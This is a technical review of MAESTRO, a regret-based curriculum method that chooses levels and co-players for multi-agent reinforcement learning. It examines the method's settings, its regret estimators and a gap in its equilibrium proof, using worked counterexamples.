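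When λ = 1, MAESTRO samples every co-player with probability 1/N, as in ordinary fictitious self-play, though it would still choose levels separately for each opponent. When λ = 0, it samples only the top co-player, and frozen copies with empty buffers never enter training.

MAESTRO also resembles PSRO, with its co-player probabilities corresponding to PSRO's meta-strategy. But MAESTRO keeps training the same student instead of training a new policy each round. It also needs only the student's own results against each co-player, so adding a co-player requires a new buffer but no further games between old policies.

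### Settings and cost

In the 2023 experiments by Samvelyan and colleagues, the students learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, from 32 games running in parallel.

| Setting | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replay, p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Levels per co-player buffer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| λ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Updates between frozen copies | 8,000 | 400 |
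| Updates in a full run | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| Game steps per update | 8,192 | 4,000 |
| Training runs | 10 | 5 |
| Time per run | about 7 days | about 15 days |

The populations stay small because copies are added infrequently. A LaserTag run adds copies after 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 updates, and any copy made at the end of the run comes too late to be used as an opponent. A MultiCarRacing run adds 11 copies. The PLR baselines had a single buffer of 4,000 levels in LaserTag and 8,000 in MultiCarRacing. By the end of training, MAESTRO could store about as many levels as the baselines in LaserTag and somewhat more in MultiCarRacing, with a separate buffer for each co-player.

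In MultiCarRacing, a car that acts at random is a poor opponent, so Samvelyan and colleagues trained the students by self-play for 400 updates before storing the first copy as a co-player. They mention this only for racing, which suggests that LaserTag students began against an untrained policy. If so, those students spent most of the first fifth of training practicing how to find a weak opponent in a maze, which would fit the early growth of the grids.

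Samvelyan and colleagues chose the settings by trying a few values for each and comparing average returns against unfamiliar opponents on separate validation levels. They tried 0.05 and 0.1 for λ, and buffers of 500 to 1,200 levels in LaserTag. The intervals they tried between copies were 2,000 to 8,000 updates in LaserTag and 200 or 400 in MultiCarRacing. In both games, the λ and interval they chose were the largest they tried, so larger values might have worked better.

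Each run used 10 CPUs and one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, so MAESTRO's 15 runs took about 145 GPU-days. The six comparison methods had the same training times, so these figures do not show whether MAESTRO needs more computation than simpler methods. Jiang and colleagues reported that single-agent training with PLR on the same type of processor took about 100 hours per run in mazes and 18 hours in car racing, compared with about 170 and 360 hours for the two-player games. The second agent doesn't account for the whole increase, because the amount of training also differed.

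### Limits of the design

MAESTRO tests each new level against only one co-player, so it may discard a level that is easy against that co-player even if it would be hard against another. It also divides these tests very unevenly among co-players. With five co-players, about 5,000 of 10,000 games are used to score new levels. The top co-player gets about 4,600 of these, and the others get 100 each. With ten co-players, the others get only 50 each.

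Some buffers fill slowly in MultiCarRacing. This can be estimated roughly by assuming that a training race lasts 125 steps, the number each of the 32 parallel games contributes to an update. The student then trains on 12,800 races between one frozen copy and the next, and plays about as many again to score new tracks. With ten co-players, one that is never at the top gets about 128 new tracks in that time. It would need nearly eight of these intervals to collect 1,000 tracks, and a full run has about 11.

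Until a buffer is full, it keeps every level the student has tried with that co-player, including levels where there is nothing left to learn. In LaserTag, 70% of replay depends on score rank, so these levels are replayed less often. If MAESTRO's buffers use the PLR settings, most replay in MultiCarRacing depends instead on how long a level has gone unplayed, so a partly filled buffer gives the student something close to random tracks.

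New co-players start at a particular disadvantage. A fifth co-player with an empty buffer waits only 50 games on average for its first game, but to get most of the games it needs a score higher than any in the other buffers, which may contain the highest-scoring of thousands of levels. If one random level in 500 would produce such a score, and the new co-player gets 2% of the games, half of them on new levels, finding one takes about 50,000 games on average. The wait will be shorter if training lowers the other co-players' scores in the meantime. MAESTRO does not copy levels from older buffers to speed this up, even though a maze that is hard against one version of the student may well be hard against the next.

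The newest co-player can also fall behind the student. In LaserTag, the latest copy of the student is 8,000 updates old, a fifth of the run, just before MAESTRO adds the next one. In MultiCarRacing, the gap is at most 9% of the run. In self-play, the opponent is always as strong as the current student, but MAESTRO gives this up to keep its scores tied to fixed opponents. Copying the student more often would narrow the gap but divide the scoring games among more buffers.

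A more basic limit is that all the co-players come from the same student. If no version of the student learns to block an overtaking car, for example, the student gets no practice against blocking. Better level selection can fix this only if the levels lead the student to discover blocking. MAESTRO also never trains a co-player to exploit the student's weaknesses.

Samvelyan and colleagues list training only a single policy as a limitation and suggest training several distinct policies at once. This would probably make the population more varied, but they chose one student partly because training several takes a lot of compute. More co-players would also mean more buffers to fill. With λ fixed at 0.1 and a population of 50, each co-player outside the top position would get 0.2% of the games, half of them on new levels.

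## Estimating regret for a level and a co-player

MAESTRO estimates regret because in games like LaserTag nobody knows the best response to each co-player. A single reference return can't replace the best response's return, because the best possible return depends on both the level and the co-player. An average return of −0.5 is bad against an opponent that barely moves, but it may be the best any policy can do against one that starts with a clear shot.

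Training a best response for every pair of level and co-player would give a good estimate of regret, but five co-players with 1,000 stored levels each would require 5,000 training runs. Samvelyan and colleagues instead used two scores that Jiang and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for single-agent training, both of which can be computed from the student's own games alone.

### Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo

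Both scores compare the student's results with its own predictions. Along with the policy, PPO trains a value function V(sₜ), which predicts the return the student will collect from step t to the end of the episode. The prediction error over one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ is the discount factor. The error is positive if the step went better than predicted.

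Positive value loss (PVL) combines these errors over an episode of T steps:

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ , 0 )

For each step t, the inner sum adds up the errors from that step to the end of the episode, with less weight on later ones. Here λ is a setting of the learning algorithm, unrelated to the λ in MAESTRO's co-player rule. In MultiCarRacing, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, so an error 20 steps later counts about a tenth as much as an immediate one. The maximum replaces negative sums with zero. Without it, positive and negative sums would cancel out over many games whenever the predictions were right on average. Dividing by T gives the average per step.

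PVL is high when the student does better than it expected, which suggests that the student could score higher on the level than it usually does. Jiang and colleagues call the estimate highly biased because it depends on the student's current policy, which may be far from the best one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) points out that hard levels are more likely to produce results worse than the student expected, which PVL leaves out.

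Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the student's best result so far:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

R_max, the highest return the student has achieved on the level, stands in for the return of the best response. V(sₜ) stands in for the student's usual return. Because R_max doesn't depend on the student's current policy, using it removes some of PVL's bias.

Samvelyan and colleagues used MaxMC in LaserTag and PVL in MultiCarRacing. MaxMC suits LaserTag, where the only reward comes at the end, but not racing, where cars earn points throughout the race. Suppose the student's best race earned 800 points and it is on course to match that. After earning 600 points, it correctly predicts 200 more, but the formula subtracts 200 from 800 and gives a shortfall of 600. Mead and colleagues therefore restrict MaxMC to games where the reward comes at the final step. In their own racing experiments,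 Jiang and colleagues had worked around the problem by comparing R_max only with V(s₀), the prediction at the start.

### What a co-player changes

When a level includes a co-player, R_max has to be recorded separately for each pair of level and co-player. Suppose the student has beaten a weak co-player in some maze but always loses to a strong one there. If both co-players share one record, R_max is 1 and the strong co-player gets the highest possible score, 1 − (−1) = 2, even if no policy could beat it in that maze. The separate records could be stored in the buffers that MAESTRO keeps for each co-player.

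Randomness in the co-player's behaviour causes a different problem. In a single-agent level without randomness, a policy could repeat the actions that led to R_max, so the best possible return is at least that high. But policies trained with PPO normally sample their actions, so even a frozen co-player can act differently in the same position. The student may win once because the opponent happened to walk into its beam, and R_max then records a return that no policy could reliably repeat.

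The record also depends on the number of games. A student that wins 5% of its games on a level against some co-player has a 5% chance of a win after one game, 64% after 20 games and over 99% after 100. MAESTRO decides whether to store a new level after a single game, so it will usually discard such a pair if the buffer is full. But once the student has won, the score can stay high, because replaying the level corrects an outdated score but can't lower R_max. Because MAESTRO gives most games to the co-player with the highest score, one lucky win among 1,000 stored levels can redirect much of the training.

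A changing opponent makes MaxMC inaccurate for longer than PVL. Under self-play, one replay brings PVL up to date, but a win against an early, weak version of the opponent stays in MaxMC's R_max for the rest of training.

### A game with only wins and losses

In a simplified version of LaserTag, a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, with no draws or discounting. The student wins a share p of its games on a given pair and correctly predicts its average return, 2p − 1, until the final step. If it has won at least once, R_max is 1, and MaxMC is 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p). If it has never won, R_max and the prediction are both −1, so MaxMC is 0.

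The table also includes the learnability score p(1 − p), which comes from later work, and the average PVL over many games, with λ set to 1.

| Student's win rate | Predicted return | MaxMC | Average PVL | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −0.9 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxMC jumps from 0 to almost 2 as soon as the student has won a game, then falls as the student improves. Among pairs with at least one win, it is highest for those with the lowest predicted return. Some cooperative methods use predicted return directly as a score. Learnability is highest for even matches and is similarly low for pairs the student almost always loses and pairs it almost always wins. Under these ideal conditions, PVL is exactly twice the learnability, because a win exceeds the prediction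 by 2(1 − p) and the student wins a share p of games.

None of these columns determines the true regret. If a best response wins a share q of its games and the student wins a share p, the regret is 2(q − p). For a pair the student has never won, the regret could be anywhere from 0, if the opponent is unbeatable, to 2, if a best response always wins. For the pair it wins 5% of the time, the regret is 1.9 if a best response always wins, but 0 if wins come only from the opponent's random mistakes.

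The example also assumes that the student's predictions are correct for each co-player, which is unlikely in MAESTRO. In LaserTag, the student's network receives its view of the grid and has a memory of the episode so far, but not the co-player's identity. In MultiCarRacing, it has no memory beyond four stacked images. At the start of a game, the network therefore makes the same prediction for every possible co-player.

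Suppose a student plays equally often against A, which it beats in 90% of games, and B, which it beats in 10%. A win returns 1 and a loss −1, and the student predicts a return of 0 against both opponents. If that prediction stays at 0 throughout the game, MaxMC is 1 for both, although correct predictions would give 0.2 for A and 1.8 for B. The average PVL is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so a teacher using PVL would favour A, the opponent the student already beats. In practice, the student may improve its predictions during the game by observing the opponent's behaviour.

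### The criticism in "No Regrets"

Prediction errors cause problems even with one agent. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots use laser distance sensors to steer around obstacles to a goal. They took a student trained with PLR and MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They then compared each level's scores with its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on that level. They multiply these terms because p is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement.

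MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the student had already mastered also got high scores. Much of the training under PLR and ACCEL went to levels where the student had little left to learn. In their buffers, the average learnability was only 0.01 to 0.02, out of a possible 0.25, and the student's average success rate was between 84% and 97%.

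Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor prediction, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't tell how hard the rest of the level will be. Their other experiments suggest that the problem is the estimates, not regret itself. When they scored levels by the failure rate, 1 − p, and included only solvable levels, students did about as well as with learnability. This score is close to true regret, but a teacher can't normally use it because the teacher would have to know which levels are solvable. When unsolvable levels were included, the score did poorly because it favoured them.

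Sampling for Learnability (SFL) regularly tests the student on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. The levels it selected had an average learnability of 0.22. In single-agent JaxNav and a standard maze game, students trained with SFL did better on their own worst levels than students trained with domain randomisation, PLR or ACCEL did on theirs. PLR and ACCEL also did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC.

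Rutherford and colleagues repeated the comparison with four robots that had to avoid each other as well as the walls. They added up the four robots' learnability on each level for SFL and averaged the robots' regret scores for PLR and ACCEL. SFL did best over five training runs, both on random maps with four robots and on hand-designed maps with up to ten robots. PLR and ACCEL did not outperform domain randomisation.

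This experiment is relevant to joint curricula but doesn't test one, because the teacher chose only the levels while all four robots learned together. Each robot's companions kept changing as they learned, so outdated values of R_max may have skewed the teacher's choices, in addition to the prediction errors. The experiment can't separate these causes because Rutherford and colleagues analysed the scores only in the single-robot version. They also left out the near-perfect regret score, which is hard to measure with several robots.

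### Learnability with opponents

Learnability has the same formula as f_var, the rule that favours evenly matched opponents in AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play. Learnability would be simple to apply to pairs of levels and co-players, but it has its own weaknesses in competitive games.

Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, but an opponent that plays at random makes the task non-deterministic. If the opponent's choices decide the game like a coin toss, every policy wins half the time, so the student's regret is zero even though learnability is at its maximum. For tasks with more than two outcomes, they suggest using the variance of the returns, but this would include variance caused only by the opponent. Self-play can also give maximum scores to many levels at once. If a level favors neither side and games never end in a draw, a student wins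 half its games against a copy of itself, so every such level gets the maximum score.

Learnability also takes more games to estimate. After one game, the observed win rate is either 0 or 1, and the estimate is always 0. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which uses the score to choose reasoning questions for a language model, gives a corrected estimate for K attempts:

learnability ≈ K/(K − 1) · p̂(1 − p̂)

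where p̂ is the observed success rate. The factor K/(K − 1) makes up for the tendency of small samples to understate variation. It can't help if the sample contains no wins, which happens 60% of the time with ten games and a true win rate of 5%. Ten games for each combination of 5,000 levels and five co-players would take 250,000 games every time the teacher refreshed its selection. Even without choosing co-players, SFL took about 25 hours per run with four robots on one graphics card, compared with 18 for ACCEL.

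A score of zero is a poor estimate of regret for a pair the student has never won, but it may still be a sensible training choice, for the same reason that XLand rejects tasks on which the agent never scores. The argument is weaker in a game like MultiCarRacing, where a losing driver can still learn from the points it collects.

### Work since 2024

Since *No Regrets*, some researchers have switched to learnability, while others have tried to improve the regret estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites Rutherford and colleagues' findings as its reason for using learnability, both to rank stored levels and to choose which ones a language model should develop further. Its experiments are in Craftax, a survival game, and do not involve choosing co-players.

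Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, kept PVL and added a second term. They trained a model to predict what happens after each of the student's actions, and added its average error to the score:

estimated regret = PVL + α · transition-prediction error

where α is a weight. Their argument is that PVL covers errors in the student's value predictions but not errors about where its actions lead. TRACED also favours levels with high "co-learnability", which measures how much the estimated regret of other levels falls after the student trains on this one. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with co-players.

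On 12 unseen mazes, TRACED students solved 66% of trials after 10,000 updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL. Robust PLR needed 20,000 updates to reach 65%. It is unclear whether TRACED's transition term or co-learnability matters more. In one set of experiments, the success rate fell from 70% to 60% without the transition term and to 50% without co-learnability. In another, it fell from 70% to 40% without the transition term and to 65% without co-learnability.

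Cho and colleagues also tested TRACED with several robots in JaxNav. TRACED did better than Robust PLR and about as well as SFL, but they used only three training runs, with a fifth of the updates Rutherford and colleagues had used. The teacher again chose only levels. TRACED might choose opponents poorly. An opponent that moves at random is hard to predict however well the student plays, so the transition term would keep its score high even if the student had nothing left to learn from it.

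Mead and colleagues take a different approach, called maximised negative advantage. It looks for moments when the student was in a good position and then did worse than it should have. In a simple form without discounting, the estimate is

regret ≥ max over t of [ rewards before step t + V(sₜ) ] − V(s₀)

Suppose a LaserTag student expects a return of −0.9 at the start, later moves behind its opponent and expects 0.6, but misses and loses. The estimated regret is 1.5, although the student has never won. MaxMC would give this pair a score of about zero. The full method averages over shorter stretches of the game to limit the effect of overoptimistic predictions. It also gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved, which would exclude this pair until the student's first win.

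The inequality holds only if the environment is deterministic and the predictions are correct. If the opponent turned its back by chance, a better policy might not get the same opportunity again. Mead and colleagues report that their score did better than PVL and MaxMC in all the environment design methods they tried, but they tested it only on single-agent tasks. *PACE* (2026) proposes using the change in the student's network parameters as the score, which avoids estimating regret. It argues that value errors bias PVL and that methods relying on complete returns are noisy and computationally demanding.

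Another option is to keep the score and improve the student's predictions. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026), PLR with PVL kept prioritizing levels that the student rarely solved in Kinetix, a set of generated physics puzzles. The mismatch was greatest in the most complex version, where the student's predictions also became worse at ranking outcomes as training went on. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues limited the size of the network's weights and changed how it learned to predict returns, the predictions ranked outcomes better and the student solved more levels, even though the rule for choosing levels stayed the same. They do not claim that the poor predictions caused the poor curriculum. A similar experiment for a joint curriculum would give the value function the co-player's identity during training.

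Of these newer scores, SFL's and TRACED's have been tried in a game with other learning agents, but only to choose levels.

 

### Training a best response for each co-player

Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a second agent against each co-player and measure how much better it does than the student. PAIRED does this for levels alone. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes a version in which both agents play a level M times, and the estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the student's average return.

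Taking the best of several returns can overestimate regret when the opponent's play involves chance. Suppose the student and the second agent both win 5% of their games, so each has an average return of −0.9. The expected best return over ten games is about −0.2, which gives an estimated regret of 0.7 although the agents are equally good. Comparing the two agents' average returns removes this error.

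What remains is the gap between the trained agent and a true best response:

true regret = (trained agent's return − student's return) + (best response's return − trained agent's return)

The teacher can measure only the first bracketed term. Suppose the student wins half its games on each of two pairs. On the first pair, the trained agent wins 60% and a best response would win 80%, so the measured regret is 0.2 and the true regret is 0.6. On the second, the trained agent and a best response both win 70%, so the measured and true regret are both 0.4. The teacher would pick the second pair, although the student has more to gain on the first. If the trained agent does worse than the student, the measured regret is negative.

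Training one agent per co-player takes far less computation than training one per pair of level and co-player, but that agent has to play well on every level, which makes a large gap more likely. In LaserTag, where a run takes about seven days, five such agents would add 35 days of computation if each needed a full run. Starting each agent from a copy of the student could shorten this. ROTATE, a method for cooperative games, trains best responses to its partners despite the extra computation. Because MAESTRO's co-players are frozen, a trained response would remain useful for the rest of the run.

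## What an equilibrium of the joint game guarantees

MAESTRO uses estimates of regret, and its training may never converge. Samvelyan and colleagues analyzed the ideal case, in which the teacher knows the true regret of every pair of level and co-player, and neither teacher nor student can gain by changing strategy alone. For two-player zero-sum games, they state a theorem that the student then plays an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who knows the level in advance. The proof has a gap, and the theorem is false in general. The weaker result that the student's largest regret over all pairs is as small as possible still holds.

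### The theorem and its corollary

In the joint game, the student chooses a policy π, and the teacher chooses a distribution D over pairs of level θ and co-player π′. They are in equilibrium when both of these hold:

π maximises the average over D of V^θ(π, π′)

D maximises the average over D of [ V^θ(π*, π′) − V^θ(π, π′) ]

Here π* is the best response to the pair. The first line means that no other policy would earn more on the teacher's mixture of pairs, and the second means that no other mixture would produce more regret.

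The theorem is about a different game, the one between the student and the co-player. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium comes with a guarantee. It rests on the minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

max over μ of min over ν of E[R(μ, ν)] = min over ν of max over μ of E[R(μ, ν)]

where μ and ν are the two players' policies and R is the payoff to the first player. Both sides equal the same number, the value of the game. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy earns at least this value on average, whatever the opponent does. If the game treats both sides alike, the value is 0, so an equilibrium player never loses on average.

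A Bayesian Nash equilibrium extends the Nash equilibrium to games where players know different things. Each player has a private type that affects the game, and everyone knows how likely the types are. A strategy specifies what a player does for each type it might have. At equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, averaged over the types it cannot see.

Samvelyan and colleagues treat the level as private information. In their −i-knowing game, i is the student and −i is everyone else. The game begins by drawing a level at random. The co-player learns which level was drawn, while the student gets only its usual observations. Suppose the only exit from the student's starting area in LaserTag is on the left in one level and on the right in another, and the student can't see the exit in either. A co-player that knows the level can wait at the exit. The student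 needs a way of searching that does best on average over the two levels.

In two-player zero-sum games, the theorem guarantees that the student at an equilibrium of the joint game plays a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the −i-knowing game, with levels drawn from a regret-maximising distribution. The corollary is that in fully observable games, where the student can see the whole level, the student plays a Nash equilibrium on every level that the teacher uses with positive probability.

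### The proof step by step

The proof starts from an equilibrium of the joint game and splits the teacher's choice into two stages. The teacher first draws a level, then draws a co-player from the distribution that D gives for that level, written ν(θ). If D is an even mixture of level 1 with co-player A and level 2 with co-player B, ν plays like A on level 1 and like B on level 2. (For levels that the teacher never uses, the proof simply sets ν(θ) to a best response to the student.)

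The student meets the same pairs as before, but ν now looks like the strategy of a single co-player that knows the level and adapts to it. No actual co-player needs this knowledge, because the teacher chooses a suitable co-player for each level.

The student and ν form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. The student is a best response to ν because its policy already earns as much as possible on the teacher's mixture, and playing on that mixture is the same as playing against ν on the teacher's levels.

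The other half must show that ν is a best response to the student. In a zero-sum game, this means that on each level ν holds the student to the lowest return that any co-player could. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that the teacher can still choose any co-player once the level is fixed, so the ones it chooses must be the best for its objective on that level. That is correct, but the teacher's objective is to maximise regret, which is the best response's return minus the student's, and both returns depend on the co-player.

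A co-player can raise the regret by playing better against the student, which lowers the second term, or by making a mistake that a best response would punish more heavily than the student does, which raises the first term. The teacher may therefore prefer a careless co-player to one that beats the student. For the same reason, regret can be used to find weaknesses in the student that only a poor opponent would reveal. The proof treats the first term as constant on each level, although the paper defines π* as the optimal policy for a given level and co-player.

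The corollary adds two observations to the theorem. Knowing the level in advance is no advantage if everyone can see it. A student that sees the level can adapt to each one separately, so a policy that is best on average must also be best on each level the teacher uses. Both observations are sound, but the corollary also requires ν to be a best response to the student, and that claim comes from the theorem.

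Samvelyan's thesis, dated October 2024 and posted online in December 2025, restates the theorem, the corollary and the proof with this step unchanged.

### A counterexample on one level

The gap matters even in a game with a single level. The example below, which comes from neither the paper nor the thesis, is small enough to check by hand. Both players see the whole level. The student chooses U or D, and at the same time the co-player chooses L or R. The co-player's payoff is the negative of the student's.

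| | Payoff against L | Payoff against R | Regret against L | Regret against R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student plays U | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Student plays D | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

U wins against the careless move L and loses a little against the careful move R. The student can guarantee 0 by playing D, and the co-player can hold the student to 0 by playing R, so the value of the game is 0. If the student plays U with any positive probability, a co-player that always plays R wins on average. The student's only Nash strategy is therefore to play D every time.

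The joint game has a different equilibrium, and only one. If the student plays U with probability p, its expected regret is 10(1 − p) against L and p against R. The teacher shifts towards whichever of L and R gives the larger regret, and the two regrets are equal when p = 10/11. If the teacher supplies L with probability q, the student earns 11q − 1 on average from U and 0 from D. The student is willing to mix U and D only if these payoffs are equal, which gives q = 1/11.

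The student now plays U in ten games out of eleven. An opponent that always plays R beats it by 10/11 (about 0.91) points per game, while Nash play would have guaranteed 0. With only one level, the co-player has nothing to learn in advance, so the −i-knowing game is the same as this game. This game is also fully observable, so the example contradicts both the theorem and the corollary.

The best response to this student is to play R every time. The teacher still supplies L in one game out of eleven because L produces the same regret as R. A best response to L would earn 10, while the student earns about 9.09 against it.

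The training results would not reveal the problem, because the student's wins against L and losses against R cancel out over the teacher's mixture. Its average return is therefore 0, the same as a Nash player's.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the gamble wins g against L and loses c against R, the student plays U with probability g/(g + c) and loses an average of gc/(g + c) per game to an opponent that always plays R. As g grows, the student plays U almost every time and its average loss approaches c.

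Unlike the game above, LaserTag and MultiCarRacing give both sides the same moves and scoring. But the theorem can also fail in symmetric games, such as a version of rock-paper-scissors where rock beats scissors for 10 points and the other two wins are still worth 1.

| Move | Probability in Nash play | Probability for the student in the joint game |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/12 | 10/12 |
| Paper | 10/12 | 1/12 |
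| Scissors | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The regret-trained student mostly plays rock, because missing a 10-point win would cause the most regret, whereas a Nash player mostly plays paper, because opponents are tempted to play rock. The student's regret is 1.75 against each of the three moves, and an opponent that always plays paper beats it by 0.75 points per game on average.

### What the equilibrium does guarantee

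The student's equilibrium policy is minimax-regret, meaning that no other policy has a smaller maximum regret. Let r be the student's expected regret at equilibrium. The teacher cannot increase this regret by choosing different pairs, so no pair gives the student a regret above r. The student cannot reduce it by changing policy, so any other policy has an expected regret of at least r on the teacher's mixture, and therefore a regret of at least r on some pair in it. In the first example, the student's maximum regret is 10/11, compared with 1 for always playing U and 10 for always playing D.

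In economics, Renou and Schlag (2008) study the same structure in *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, where players are unsure whether their opponents are rational. They prove that a strategy minimises a player's largest regret exactly when it forms an equilibrium with some belief about the opponents, in the same sense as the student and teacher do here. They also point out that such a player behaves just like one who holds that belief and maximises expected payoff under it. For a MAESTRO student, the teacher's mixture corresponds to the belief.

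The argument doesn't use the co-player's payoff, so it also applies to cooperative games, games with mixed interests and games with more than two players. At an approximate equilibrium, where the teacher could gain at most ε by switching strategies and the student could reduce its expected regret by at most δ, the student's largest regret is at most ε + δ above the lowest possible.

The guarantee also covers levels that the teacher never uses, but it can be weak there. Suppose the first example had a second level on which the student chooses between 0 and −0.5 points. Choosing −0.5 gives a regret of 0.5, which is below 10/11, so the teacher would never use the level and the student could keep making the worse choice at equilibrium. The introduction to the MAESTRO paper says that in fully observable settings the student attains a Nash policy "in every environment against every rational agent".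 The corollary would not support this even if it were correct, because it covers only levels in the support. The same weakness appears in single-agent training when some level has a regret that no policy can remove.

### When regret and Nash play agree

The proof becomes valid if, on each level, the best-response return is the same against every co-player. This return is the first term of regret, so the co-player that maximizes regret on a level also minimizes the student's return. That is the missing step, so the theorem and the corollary then hold.

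The condition has to hold only for co-players that don't randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, where every win is worth 1, a best response earns 1 against "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" alike, so the joint game leads to the Nash strategy of playing each move a third of the time. A co-player that randomises is harder to exploit, since a best response to an even mixture of the three moves earns 0. But it never produces more regret than drawing one of the three fixed co-players, so adding it to the teacher's options changes nothing. Renou and Schlag likewise measure regret against opponents' definite actions and then average.

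If the condition holds only approximately, the conclusion also holds approximately. Suppose best-response returns on a fully observable level differ by at most Δ across co-players. Any co-player the teacher chooses then falls short of the strongest opponent by at most Δ, and the student's average return on a level the teacher uses is at most Δ below the level's value. This bound can be very loose. In the first example, Δ is 10 but the shortfall is 0.91.

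LaserTag probably comes closer to meeting the condition than MultiCarRacing. Every win in LaserTag is worth 1 point before discounting, so a best response earns about the same against all opponents it can reliably beat. The condition fails when a best response can beat some opponents but not others, for example because one shoots immediately from a good starting position and another wanders off. In MultiCarRacing, the score depends on how many tiles each car reaches first, so a best response earns much more against a slow driver than against a fast one.

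The condition would be unnecessary if the teacher compared the student's return with the value of the level instead of with the best response to each co-player. On a fully observable level, a Nash player always earns at least the value, so it would have no shortfall anywhere. The student at equilibrium would therefore have no shortfall on any level against any opponent, including on levels outside the support. An unfair level would not distort the choice, because its value would already reflect the disadvantage. But the teacher would need to know the value of every level, which is 0 for a symmetric level and otherwise requires solving the game. The teacher would also have no reason to show the student careless opponents that it fails to exploit.

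### Whether Nash play is the better aim

Losing the theorem's guarantee matters less if the student will meet opponents that make mistakes. In the first example, the regret-trained student earns more than a Nash player against any opponent that plays L in more than one of every eleven games. Against an opponent that plays L half the time, the student earns about 4.1 points per game, while the Nash player earns nothing.

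Halpern and Pass (2008) describe a more extreme case, the Traveler's Dilemma, in *Iterated Regret Minimization*. Two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical damaged luggage. If the claims match, both receive that amount. If they differ, the traveller who claimed less receives the lower amount plus $2, and the other receives the lower amount minus $2. Each traveller does best by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

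Minimising the largest regret instead allows any claim from $96 to $100. Halpern and Pass then apply the rule again, assuming the other traveller also claims an amount in this range, and arrive at $97. In an experiment they report, 51 members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies, which then played each other. A claim of $97 had the highest average payoff, $85.09, while those who claimed $2 averaged $3.92.

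Renou and Schlag find a similar effect among firms that compete on price. In the standard Nash analysis, each firm undercuts the others until prices fall to cost and nobody makes a profit. If the firms want to limit their regret, they charge more in case their rivals' prices turn out to be high, and they make a profit.

Both examples are non-zero-sum games in which cooperation benefits everyone. In a zero-sum game, an opponent can exploit whatever the student gives up. A student that gambles ten times out of eleven does well against opponents of mixed ability but badly against an opponent that has learned to exploit it. Which result matters more depends on the opponents the student will face.

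A player that can adapt during a match does not have to choose in advance between limiting its losses and exploiting its opponent. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) shows that in symmetric zero-sum games played over many rounds, a player can keep its total expected loss below a constant while its winnings against an exploitable opponent grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A LaserTag student has little opportunity for this, because its memory covers only the current episode, which ends at the first tag.

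### From the theorem to MAESTRO's training runs

Even a corrected theorem would not cover most of what Samvelyan and colleagues tested. The theorem requires a zero-sum game, and of their two games, only LaserTag is zero-sum. The corollary applies to neither game, because each agent sees only part of its surroundings.

In MultiCarRacing, which is only approximately zero-sum, a rival can hurt the student without helping itself. The co-player that gives the student its lowest return might force both cars off the road, greatly reducing its own score. A rational rival would not drive like that, so the student would be preparing for a saboteur and would not be in a Nash equilibrium with any co-player. The equal-returns condition doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that the teacher picks the co-player that is worst for the student. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds, since it doesn't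 depend on the rival's score.

The next gap is in the population of co-players. The proof lets the teacher choose any policy as a co-player, whereas MAESTRO chooses among a few frozen copies of the student, so the guarantee covers only those copies. If every co-player in the first example played L, the student would learn to play U every time. Its regret over the population would be zero, but it would lose a point per game against any opponent that played R.

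The proof also assumes that the co-player knows the level. Samvelyan and colleagues justify this by saying that each co-player is "co-evolved for maximal performance against the student" on the levels in its buffer. But in the algorithm, each co-player is a copy of the student whose weights are frozen before its buffer contains any levels, and it has no better view of the maze than the student. Knowledge of the level can therefore come only from how MAESTRO pairs levels with copies. It can store a level with a copy that happens to turn the right way there, but it has few copies to choose from, and so little choice of behaviour.

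MAESTRO also sets minimum probabilities for co-players and replays levels that have not been played for a long time, so its teacher does not purely maximise regret. If its buffers use the settings listed for PLR, about 36% of training episodes in LaserTag and 73% in MultiCarRacing use pairs chosen at least partly by these two rules. The teacher's mixture may therefore fall well short of maximising regret, and any shortfall adds to ε in the bound above.

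Errors in the regret scores also add to ε. If every score is within η of the true regret, a teacher that maximises the scores comes within 2η of the highest possible regret. But one lucky win can give a pair with no true regret a MaxMC score close to the maximum, and an error that large makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

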